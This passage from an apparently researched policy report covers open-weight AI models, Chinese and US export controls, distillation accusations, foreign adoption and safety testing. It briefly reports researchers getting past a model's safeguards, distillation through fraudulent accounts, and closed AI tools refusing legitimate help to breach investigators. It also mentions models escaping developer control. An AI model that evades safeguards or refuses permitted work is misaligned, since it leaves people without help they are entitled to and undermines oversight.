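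These events could mean that Beijing has begun to close its models. The July talks covered unreleased models, and the top-ten test will catch the best Chinese models as long as they compete with the American ones. The draft also gives the commerce ministry a formal opportunity to intervene after a model is trained and before it is published. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), written in July before the draft, did not predict that Chinese open models would disappear, but advised readers to stop assuming that every future release would be open.

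The other interpretation is that Beijing wants to keep the models open and have some control over how they spread. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, and it offers extra help for exports between WAICO's members. Analysts cited in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say companies can still export restricted technologies if they follow the rules. The draft resembles Chen Bing's tiers but is looser, because Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier models, while the draft would give their open releases an automatic licence.

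The evidence so far suggests that Beijing is managing openness. The quick registrations and the release of K3.1 Pro have happened, while the stricter limits are still proposals that officials discussed in private. However, state media and companies both have reasons to make the process look easy, and a few weeks of light treatment are weak evidence of how officials would handle a much more capable model.

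Webster thinks such a model could change the government's mind if it made cyberattacks on China much easier. He is less persuaded that officials fear dissidents will use open models, because officials already watch China's internet closely and the best models need expensive computers. A joint American and British government analysis in July 2026 rated recent Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber ability. That weakness may explain why Beijing let companies publish them.

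Outsiders may not notice if the policy changes. The ministry could privately ask a company to offer its next model only through an API, and the company could call this a business decision, which is how Chinese lab leaders have explained Alibaba's closed Qwen models.

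## Washington: promoting open models and debating limits

Beijing's draft would require a licence for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The United States had set the same threshold 21 months earlier, in a rule that exempted published weights. Since then the US government has started promoting open models, and in 2026 officials began to argue over whether to let American companies use Chinese open models.

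### The diffusion rule and the AI Action Plan

The Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. It also required a licence to send the weights of a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold to companies based outside the United States and 18 close allies.

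Published weights needed no licence at any size, because American export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain. Officials also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so a strong open release would have exempted some closed models too. No open model had yet passed the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, a little over a third of the threshold.

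As in Beijing's draft, a company would have found it harder to share its weights with one foreign bank than to release them publicly. The department accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at the time.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would withdraw it. It objected mainly that the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries.

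The administration's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. It said that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in academic research, and therefore had "geostrategic value". This applies Katz and Shapiro's reasoning about popular products to a country. The plan let each developer decide whether to publish its models. It promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models, and it told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship.

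The plan came with little money. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million for the non-profit institute Ai2 to build open models for science. That is less than the $200 million that Kotasthane and colleagues estimate for training one leading open-weight model in 2026.

President Trump also signed an order on 23 July 2025 creating the American AI exports programme. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government helps them with finance and diplomacy. The models can be open or closed. Unlike open weights, which can spread without any American supplier, an export package earns money for American companies and keeps the customer dependent on them.

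### The distillation accusations

American developers forbid distillation in their terms and mostly refuse customers in China, so anyone there who wants to collect a closed model's answers on a large scale has to hide their identity. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed some 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also reported distillation attacks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

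In April the White House accused China of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns, as MeriTalk reported, and two House committees opened an investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published joint findings on 20 November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. They also wrote that federal investigations had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, so the accusation no longer relies only on American companies' logs.

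Evidence that laboratories collected the answers doesn't show how much they improved the laboratories' models. If the average exchange was 2,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. Distillation on that scale can't have replaced the main stage of training, but it could have helped a good deal in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and use tools from far fewer examples.

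Officials usually call distillation theft, but its legal status is less clear. The US Copyright Office says that copyright does not protect machine-generated text without enough human authorship, so a developer may have to rely on contract, fraud or trade-secret law instead. Chinese users are also hard to sue in American courts. Technical defences don't require a lawsuit. In October 2026 Anthropic began to stop customers from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped some of them extract Claude's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

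### The letter, the alliance and Anthropic's reply

Within days of Kimi K3's release on 16 July 2026, some officials reportedly wanted to restrict Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". The administration considered sanctions against laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

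Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter on 24 July. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. The list later grew to more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a signed statement, argues that open models lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but says open models could still be safer because many outsiders can examine them. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions", help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws that leave ordinary distillation alone.

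Three days later Nvidia and more than 100 partners formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share defensive tools, and asked governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open frontier systems. Their best evidence was a recent break-in at Hugging Face. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools could not distinguish the company's investigators from attackers and refused to help. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

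The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a post published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, which it could do without publishing them. His second was misuse by criminals and terrorists. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help against such misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

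| Party | What it asked for in 2026 | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | no blanket restrictions; public spending on shared defences | chips to everyone who runs a model |
| Microsoft, Amazon | no premature restrictions | computing, including hosted open models |
| Meta | no premature restrictions | advertising, and access to its closed models |
| OpenAI | help against distillation; no premature restrictions | access to closed models |
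| Anthropic | chip limits, action against distillation, mandatory tests | access to closed models |
| DoorDash and other software users | no premature restrictions | products that cost less to run on cheap models |

Every party in the table asked for something that would help its business, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits. The signatories are right about cost and control, as the experience of Llama's and Qwen's users shows. Their comparison with open-source software is weaker, because nobody can find a fault by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can by reading code. Outsiders can still test an open model far more thoroughly than a closed one.

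The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can switch off or restrict. It also counts against restricting models by country, because the model that worked, GLM 5.2, comes from the Chinese company Zhipu. A ban on Chinese weights would have prevented Hugging Face from using it.

Amodei doubted that wide access always favours defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, so the balance may differ between fields. But the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that a biological attacker also needs skills, materials and a laboratory, and that closed models can supply much of the same text.

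Amodei's argument against a ban is more believable because a ban would have protected Anthropic from cheap competition. Anthropic's other requests do serve its interests, since limits on chips and distillation would slow its rivals. Mandatory tests would cost Anthropic money too, but they would be harder for open models to pass if the testers first removed the safeguards, as an attacker could. The Next Web reported that the Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee hinted at a commercial motive for not signing the letter.

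In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is under existing law. If so, Anthropic was asking for less in private than Amodei had asked for in July.

OpenAI has also changed its emphasis. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that created security risks. It then said it did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek's, only to set conditions for countries that wanted American computing. By July 2026 it had published gpt-oss, so a broad restriction could hurt the company.

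### Is it dumping?

Some of the argument is about trade. If a company sells abroad below its home price or its costs, and this injures an industry in the importing country, that country can treat the sales as dumping and charge extra duties. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats the dumping argument as the more plausible version of the case against Chinese weights, though still contested.

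Chinese open models fit the definition of dumping only partly. Zhipu and MiniMax lose money, but the weights are free in China too, and foreign customers may pay several times the Chinese price for the same hosted service. Customs officers also can't collect a duty on a free download. Nvidia and Meta give models away too, and each expects to earn the money back elsewhere, a familiar business strategy whether or not it harms competitors.

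The committee chairmen instead compared Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The comparison is useful for a business that has built a Chinese model deep into its products, since replacing the model could take months. But it is misleading about control, because a supplier can keep access to network equipment through updates and maintenance, whereas a model on a company's own machines need not send anything to its developer. The model could still contain hidden faults or political bias, which an American buyer would have to find by testing.

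### What a ban could reach

People often confuse two possible bans, one on American developers publishing weights and one on Americans using Chinese weights. The officials who reacted to K3 were mostly discussing the second. The analyst Paul Triolo, cited in Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, lists several legal routes to it: rules on what agencies buy, conditions on federal contractors, a ban limited to critical infrastructure, controls on the technology supply chain, and an emergency order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

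The Entity List, by contrast, would do little against downloads, because it does not stop anyone from receiving a file that a listed company has published. Zhipu is already on the list, and people still download its GLM models. Financial sanctions would go further, because they could forbid an American cloud company from paying Moonshot its share of revenue from K3. An emergency order might also fail in court. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because the emergency law exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would treat model weights as such materials. In 2024 Congress avoided that problem by passing a separate law that required app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

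| Who the rule covers | What it could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | use on government systems | use everywhere else |
| Federal contractors | use in work for the government | hidden use inside products they buy |
| Cloud companies | sale of a hosted Chinese model | customers installing the weights on rented machines |
| Hosting sites such as Hugging Face | downloads from that site | downloads from Chinese sites and private copies |
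| American companies generally | open use by firms that obey the law | use abroad, and by criminals |

The government can enforce the rule most easily on its own systems. Enforcing it on cloud providers would work best for very large models such as K3, which few people can run on their own machines. American start-ups and businesses are the users most likely to obey, and the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that they would bear most of the burden, because they use open models to keep data on their own machines.

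Congress could make hosting sites more careful without banning anything. War on the Rocks discusses whether Hugging Face should have some legal duty to check the models it distributes, much as app stores screen programs. Such checks could catch a file with hidden code, but a site would struggle to detect harmful behavior trained into the weights.

Labels are another milder option. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the House committees recommended a standard for recording where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot. A label would let a customer such as a bank find that out.

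Deciding what the label should say is harder. Meta trained the original weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and DeepSeek then trained them further on answers from its own model. A rule based on where the original weights came from would label the model American, while one based on who trained it last would label it Chinese. Testing the finished model would be more useful than either label if the concern is bad behaviour, but its origin matters more if the concern is dependence on Chinese suppliers.

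### A safe harbour in exchange for weights

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed encouraging American releases instead. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to act together. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shared a list of suspected distillers and all refused to serve them, a customer on the list could accuse them of an illegal boycott. The laboratories have therefore asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security.

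The institute would grant it only to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Independent evaluators would check each model's risks before release, and a model that failed would stay closed. Developers could then plan around the next American release, which they can't do now because each company releases models when it chooses. Any cloud company could host the models, so competition would push prices towards the cost of computing, as in the rows with many sellers in the earlier worked example.

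The terms would be hard to set. The laboratories would lose little by releasing an old, weak model, but few people would choose it over K3.1 Pro. A strong one would take paying customers from its developer. Rivals could also run it themselves and distil as many of its answers as they liked, because the developer would have no account to block, yet the laboratories want the safe harbour largely to prevent distillation. Amazon and Meta already publish strong models, so they would gain the legal protection while giving up very little. A company that sells only closed access might refuse the trade.

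### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. For open weights, it matters most when the regulator can use that power, because an order to stop distributing a model can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

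Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July version let developers decide whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model justified the danger, although the government could halt deployment afterwards. Intervening after release is tolerable for a closed model but much less useful for an open one, because people may already have downloaded the weights.

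The July version also defined catastrophic risk in a way that could favour open releases. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines it as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. When the risk is that a model helps someone make a weapon, the definition counts only assistance "not otherwise publicly available". An American developer could therefore argue that its own release added no catastrophic risk if a published Chinese model already gave the same help. The definition has no such exception for a model that attacks computers without human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

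The July version also tied its duties to a developer's size. It put heavier duties on developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending, and the heaviest on those above $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Zhipu, whose model helped Hugging Face and which worries the House committees, spent about $300 million on research in the first half of 2026. If qualifying spending means research spending, Zhipu would fall below the middle tier.

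Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter and would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Prior approval suits open weights best, because the regulator would decide while the developer still held the only copy. The requirement would do nothing about weights that a foreign company publishes without approval.

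The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could cover a break-in by an AI agent acting on its own, but probably not one by a hacker using a model. With an open model, a court would also have to decide whether the original developer or someone else who fine-tuned it was responsible. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

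Congress also advanced a bill in September that would publicise the risks of Chinese open models and encourage people to adopt American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Federal policy in December 2026

None of the three bills is law, and the United States has no general ban on Chinese open weights. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

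The firmest restriction is on the government itself. In October the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. The order names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't cover Qwen or Kimi. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all models from countries the United States treats as adversaries, but Congress has not passed it. The House committees' proposals for contractors and critical infrastructure are only recommendations.

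In June, Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine some American models up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House told companies how these reviews would work. It asks developers to submit closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The White House could include an open model later if the model's abilities rose sharply. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework's text was still secret.

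The review is voluntary, but companies have reason to cooperate because the government showed in June that it could intervene, when its controls led Anthropic to suspend its newest models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that any reason for testing closed models also applies to open ones. Testers can remove an open model's safeguards before measuring what it can do, which answers the objection that testing safeguards is pointless when users can strip them in minutes.

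The exemption made little difference in August, because the best American open models were well behind the closed ones and would probably have missed the threshold. Since then, Meta has published Muse Spark Open and Amazon has published Ergo. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group led by the Director of National Intelligence, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

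## Countries that adopt: what the releaser gains abroad

In June 2026, US controls cut off customers in other countries from Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, officials ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

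Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that these included Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a stricter filter. Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations at first.

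Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic's older models kept working, but many Europeans took the episode as a warning. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* describes it as the moment when a much-discussed "kill switch" became real.

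### Why downloaded weights keep working

Anthropic could switch its models off because every request came to machines it controlled. People who run downloaded weights send the developer no requests, so neither the developer nor its government can cut them off. Huawei was in a similar position in 2019, when it lost the Play Store but kept Android's published code. Three months before the suspension of Anthropic's models, Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government which holds the weights can use a model on its own terms, whatever happens to the supplier.

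This protection is limited because many people use open models through a cloud company, and a government can order a cloud company in its territory to stop serving foreigners. The customer can then take the same weights to another host, which nobody could do with Fable 5. But the new host needs enough chips, which is harder to arrange for a model as large as Kimi K3. An adopter that no longer depends on the developer may therefore still depend on whoever supplies the computers.

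### What buyers did afterwards

Ramp, an American company that handles business spending, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay, and the share paying Anthropic rose between June and October. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that it was 43.5 per cent in July, up 1.1 points from June. By October it was 44.8 per cent, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

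*Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites Databricks figures showing that open models' share of the tokens used by its business customers rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in November. Spending shifted less, because open models are cheaper. If their tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones, 30.9 per cent of tokens would account for about 4 per cent of spending.

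The timing doesn't fit the suspension very well either. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July. The companies that explained their choices mostly talked about cost and quality. Thomson Reuters, for example, moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built from Qwen, and its technology chief said specialising an open model could give good results at lower cost. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of the order to 17.7 per cent the following week, but Zhipu released GLM-5.2 that same week and it immediately took 4.7 per cent.

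Ramp's customers are mostly American, and Americans had the least reason to fear another such order. Neither Ramp nor Databricks reports foreign buyers separately, so their figures can't show whether companies in Germany or Brazil changed suppliers because of the order. Fable 5 was also only three days old when it disappeared, so few businesses had come to depend on it.

### Singapore

AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first versions from scratch in 2023 and has since started from other developers' weights. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3, a model trained on 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba helped with the training, and AI Singapore contributed its knowledge of the region's languages. The model's 32 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at half a byte each, so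 it fits on a good laptop.

Alibaba gained a respected government-backed partner and evidence that Qwen works well in Southeast Asia. It did not gain an exclusive customer, because AI Singapore had released a version of SEA-LION built on Google's Gemma 3 a few months earlier. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) calls the region's mixing of American and Chinese models a "sophisticated hedge" against depending on either country. AI Singapore also publishes SEA-LION's weights, so a Thai or Indonesian company that uses the model may never deal with Alibaba.

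| Adopter | Model | Weights it started from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Singapore | SEA-LION v2 (2024) | Meta's Llama 3 |
| AI Singapore | SEA-LION v3 (2024) | Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| AI Singapore | SEA-LION v4 (2025) | Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Sunflower (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | newer Sunflower models (2026) | Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 |
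| Awarri, with Nigeria's government | N-ATLAS (2025) | Meta's Llama |

### African developers

Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, and the leading models handle only the most widely spoken ones well. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model focused on one region can cover the others more efficiently. Akera and several co-authors work at Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that built its Sunflower models by training Qwen3 further on local languages. Chinese state radio, retelling a New York Times article from August 2026, describes a Ugandan coffee grower who uses Sunflower to discuss crops and farm management with other people.

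The Times, quoted in Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa*, presented Ernest Mwebaze of Sunbird as one of thousands of African developers who had turned to Chinese models in the past year. But Sunbird has also chosen an American model, Google's Gemma, for newer work, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as the Chinese model Qwen3 and need less computing to run. They also fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which helps where many people can't read.

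Munga says African developers choose models mainly for affordability, access and agency, meaning control over what they build. Qwen and Gemma both meet these needs because developers can download and alter them. Munga counts 83,000 derivatives of Google's models on Hugging Face, roughly half Qwen's total, so the American alternative is popular too. Munga thinks developers are choosing what China offers and would reconsider if American companies offered something competitive.

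Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* covers 69 African languages in text and speech, and its *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* covers 67 in text. Sunbird could therefore lose either supplier, Google or Alibaba, and still have a model for most of its users.

Nigeria's government backed N-ATLAS, a model that the start-up Awarri built on Meta's Llama. According to Africa Global Politics' *The AI Race in Africa* (2026), Awarri fine-tuned Llama on more than 400 million tokens of Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 on about 39,000 times as much text, so an adopter can get a national model for a tiny fraction of the original's cost. This explains why governments accept foreign weights and why few of them could replace the original developer.

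### Europe and Mistral

Europe has its own developer, Mistral, which released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026, according to The Next Web. Mistral raised about €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML holds about 11 per cent of the company, DW reported. A European company that downloads Large 4 does not depend on Washington or Beijing for the model itself.

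A country that adopts Mistral's Large 4 still needs somewhere to run it. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about a terabyte and needs at least 13 H100 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Mistral trained its previous large model on Nvidia chips too. It has also sold some models, such as Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, only as a service, without releasing the weights.

European companies have mostly responded to the suspension by spreading their risk across several AI providers. Siemens uses DeepSeek, Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron alongside other American and European models, according to Traders Union's *European firms reduce reliance on American AI providers*, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. Executives from both companies said they had already begun to diversify.

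European Cloud (2026) cites a survey by the ifo Institute, a German economic research organisation, in which nearly nine in ten firms used American digital services but only 32 per cent considered this very risky. Of the firms that were aware of the risks, 42 per cent planned no counter-measures. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagree about what governments should do. Some want a large joint investment in European models, while others think Europe can't catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

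### Political rules in the weights

A country might influence adopters through the political training its developers give the models they release. Chinese developers do this training under 2023 rules that require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from inside and outside China 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's refused 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The center belongs to a rival government, but its finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

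The effect abroad may be smaller than these figures suggest. When the center tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. Adopters can also retrain a model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions the original avoided.

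Most adopters have no particular reason to remove a model's original political training. Sunbird and AI Singapore trained for languages, so some of it probably survives in their models. A farmer asking about coffee would rarely encounter it, but a student asking about Taiwan might. A plausible answer that leaves something out is much harder to notice than a refusal. American officials also want open models to spread their country's values, and the 2025 AI Action Plan called for open models "founded on American values".

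This channel exists, but its effect on opinion is unproven. Pan and Xu measured what models answer, not what readers come to believe. A releaser may also lose from it, because an adopter that discovers the censorship has a reason to choose another model.

### Reliance on the next version

Sharma argues that adopters depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. A model falls behind as rivals improve, and few adopters can train a successor themselves. A releaser could in principle demand something in return for continuing to publish.

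To see how much that threat is worth, suppose a ministry values its current model at 100, the developer's next version at 130, and a rival's new model at 125. If the developer withholds the next version, a ministry that holds the current weights can keep using them or pay the switching cost and move to the rival. If the model is a closed service and the developer ends access, the ministry must pay the switching cost and move. The table gives the ministry's loss in each case, compared with getting the next version.

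| Situation | Ministry holds the weights | Ministry uses a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Rival available, switching costs 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Rival available, switching costs 40 | 30 | 45 |
| No rival | 30 | 130 |

If switching costs 40, for example, moving to the rival is worth only 125 − 40 = 85, so a ministry with the weights keeps its old model and loses 130 − 100 = 30. With downloaded weights, the loss can't exceed the improvement that the developer withholds. The owner of a closed service can make a much stronger threat, but only when the customer has no alternative. The table ignores the disruption while a customer of a closed service switches, which could matter a lot to a hospital.

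The loss grows if the developer withholds several versions in a row and no rival keeps up. Sharma worries that fine-tuned models, tools and trained engineers will accumulate around Chinese models faster than adopters can move them. For now Sharma considers the dependence shallow, because a ministry could still retrain on an American model next quarter.

A releaser also can't easily aim the threat at one country. Once Alibaba publishes a new Qwen, people everywhere can copy it, so punishing Malaysia would mean withholding the weights from friendly countries and from Alibaba's own potential customers. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that Beijing's support for open models may not last, and Beijing could use its export rules to hold back future releases, but doing so would end the giveaway for everyone. It would be easier to deny one country something unpublished, such as a stronger model or engineers'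 help.

The end of Llama is the nearest thing to a test of whether a releaser can pressure a country by withholding new models. Meta stopped updating the family that Nigeria's N-ATLAS was built on, but Nigeria kept its model and could build the next one on Gemma or Qwen. Meta had no political aim, so the case shows how withholding can harm an adopter but not whether a government would make concessions to avoid that harm.

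### Computers, training and goodwill

Sharma thinks the stronger dependence comes from what Chinese companies sell around the models, and compares this with telecoms. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state-backed credit to build a national network without asking it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia then had so little bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

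Huawei has a cloud region in Egypt, where it launched an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. A country that rents Huawei's machines and employs engineers who know its software would find it much harder to switch suppliers than a country that only downloaded Qwen. The seller can also end a cloud contract or stop supplying chips, whereas it can't take back a downloaded model.

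Countries that adopt the weights don't have to buy the rest of the package. Qwen and DeepSeek run on Nvidia chips, and Sharma notes that African governments' AI projects depend heavily on American clouds and grants. Huawei also can't make enough AI chips for China, let alone for export. The package could become more attractive if Chinese developers tuned their models for Chinese chips first and Huawei solved its supply problems.

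Malaysia's experience shows that the United States has this kind of leverage today. In 2025 Malaysia's government announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The free Chinese model gave Beijing no comparable influence over the decision.

Goodwill is harder to measure. Chinese state radio says that Chinese companies give African developers free computing and hands-on engineering help, that two decades of building telecoms networks and roads had already earned trust, and that developers found American AI companies almost absent. State radio has an obvious interest in this account, though Sunbird did build its first Sunflower models on Qwen. The free computing and engineering help may have earned more goodwill than the weights did, since Google's weights are also free.

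### The soft-power argument

Soft power is influence that comes from attraction instead of threats or payment. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue that the US and Chinese governments now treat open models as a source of soft power, and that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology. They want Washington to increase its support for American open models, adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) argues more broadly that AI will reshape policing, schools and legal systems in much of the world and give "vast soft and hard power" to the countries that supply it.

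Evidence from Singapore, Uganda and Europe supports the view that adopters hedge. A releaser also has little leverage over them because it can't take back the weights, and the June suspension supports this by contrast. But soft power doesn't need a threat, so a country could still gain if developers look to it for new ideas or officials are readier to listen to it. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the spread of Qwen strengthens China's bid to lead in writing international AI rules through WAICO, its new cooperation organisation.

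That argument holds only if adoption changes what governments do. Many of WAICO's founding members may already have had close ties with China, which could explain both their membership and their use of Chinese models. Singapore chose Qwen for one model and Gemma for another, apparently because of languages and cost. An American programme to spread open models is likely to win equally modest loyalty. Daniels and Dohmen's proposals could still be worthwhile because they would give adopters cheaper, more adaptable models.

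China also gains, whether or not other countries are loyal to it, because its weights make being cut off by a closed supplier less harmful. In the ministry example, having a rival to move to reduces the loss from a cut-off from 130 to between 15 and 45. Good Chinese weights provide that alternative to any country with enough computers to run them, which makes orders like the one in June less threatening. Neil Shah, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) four days after that order, called it "a great move for China".

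## Safety tests and the argument that someone else will release anyway

A developer cannot cut off anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, whether that is a ministry or a criminal. Before publishing, it therefore has to judge how much harm the worst users could do with the model and how much of that harm they could do without it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that release decisions should weigh the difference, called the marginal risk. If 20 of 1,000 would-be attackers would succeed with existing tools and 23 would succeed with a new model, the model's marginal risk is the three additional successes.

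A developer with business reasons to publish a model has an interest in finding that its risks are low, so it matters who does the testing. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models itself in 2025. Most of the public evidence on Kimi K3's risks came from two governments and a private security firm.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

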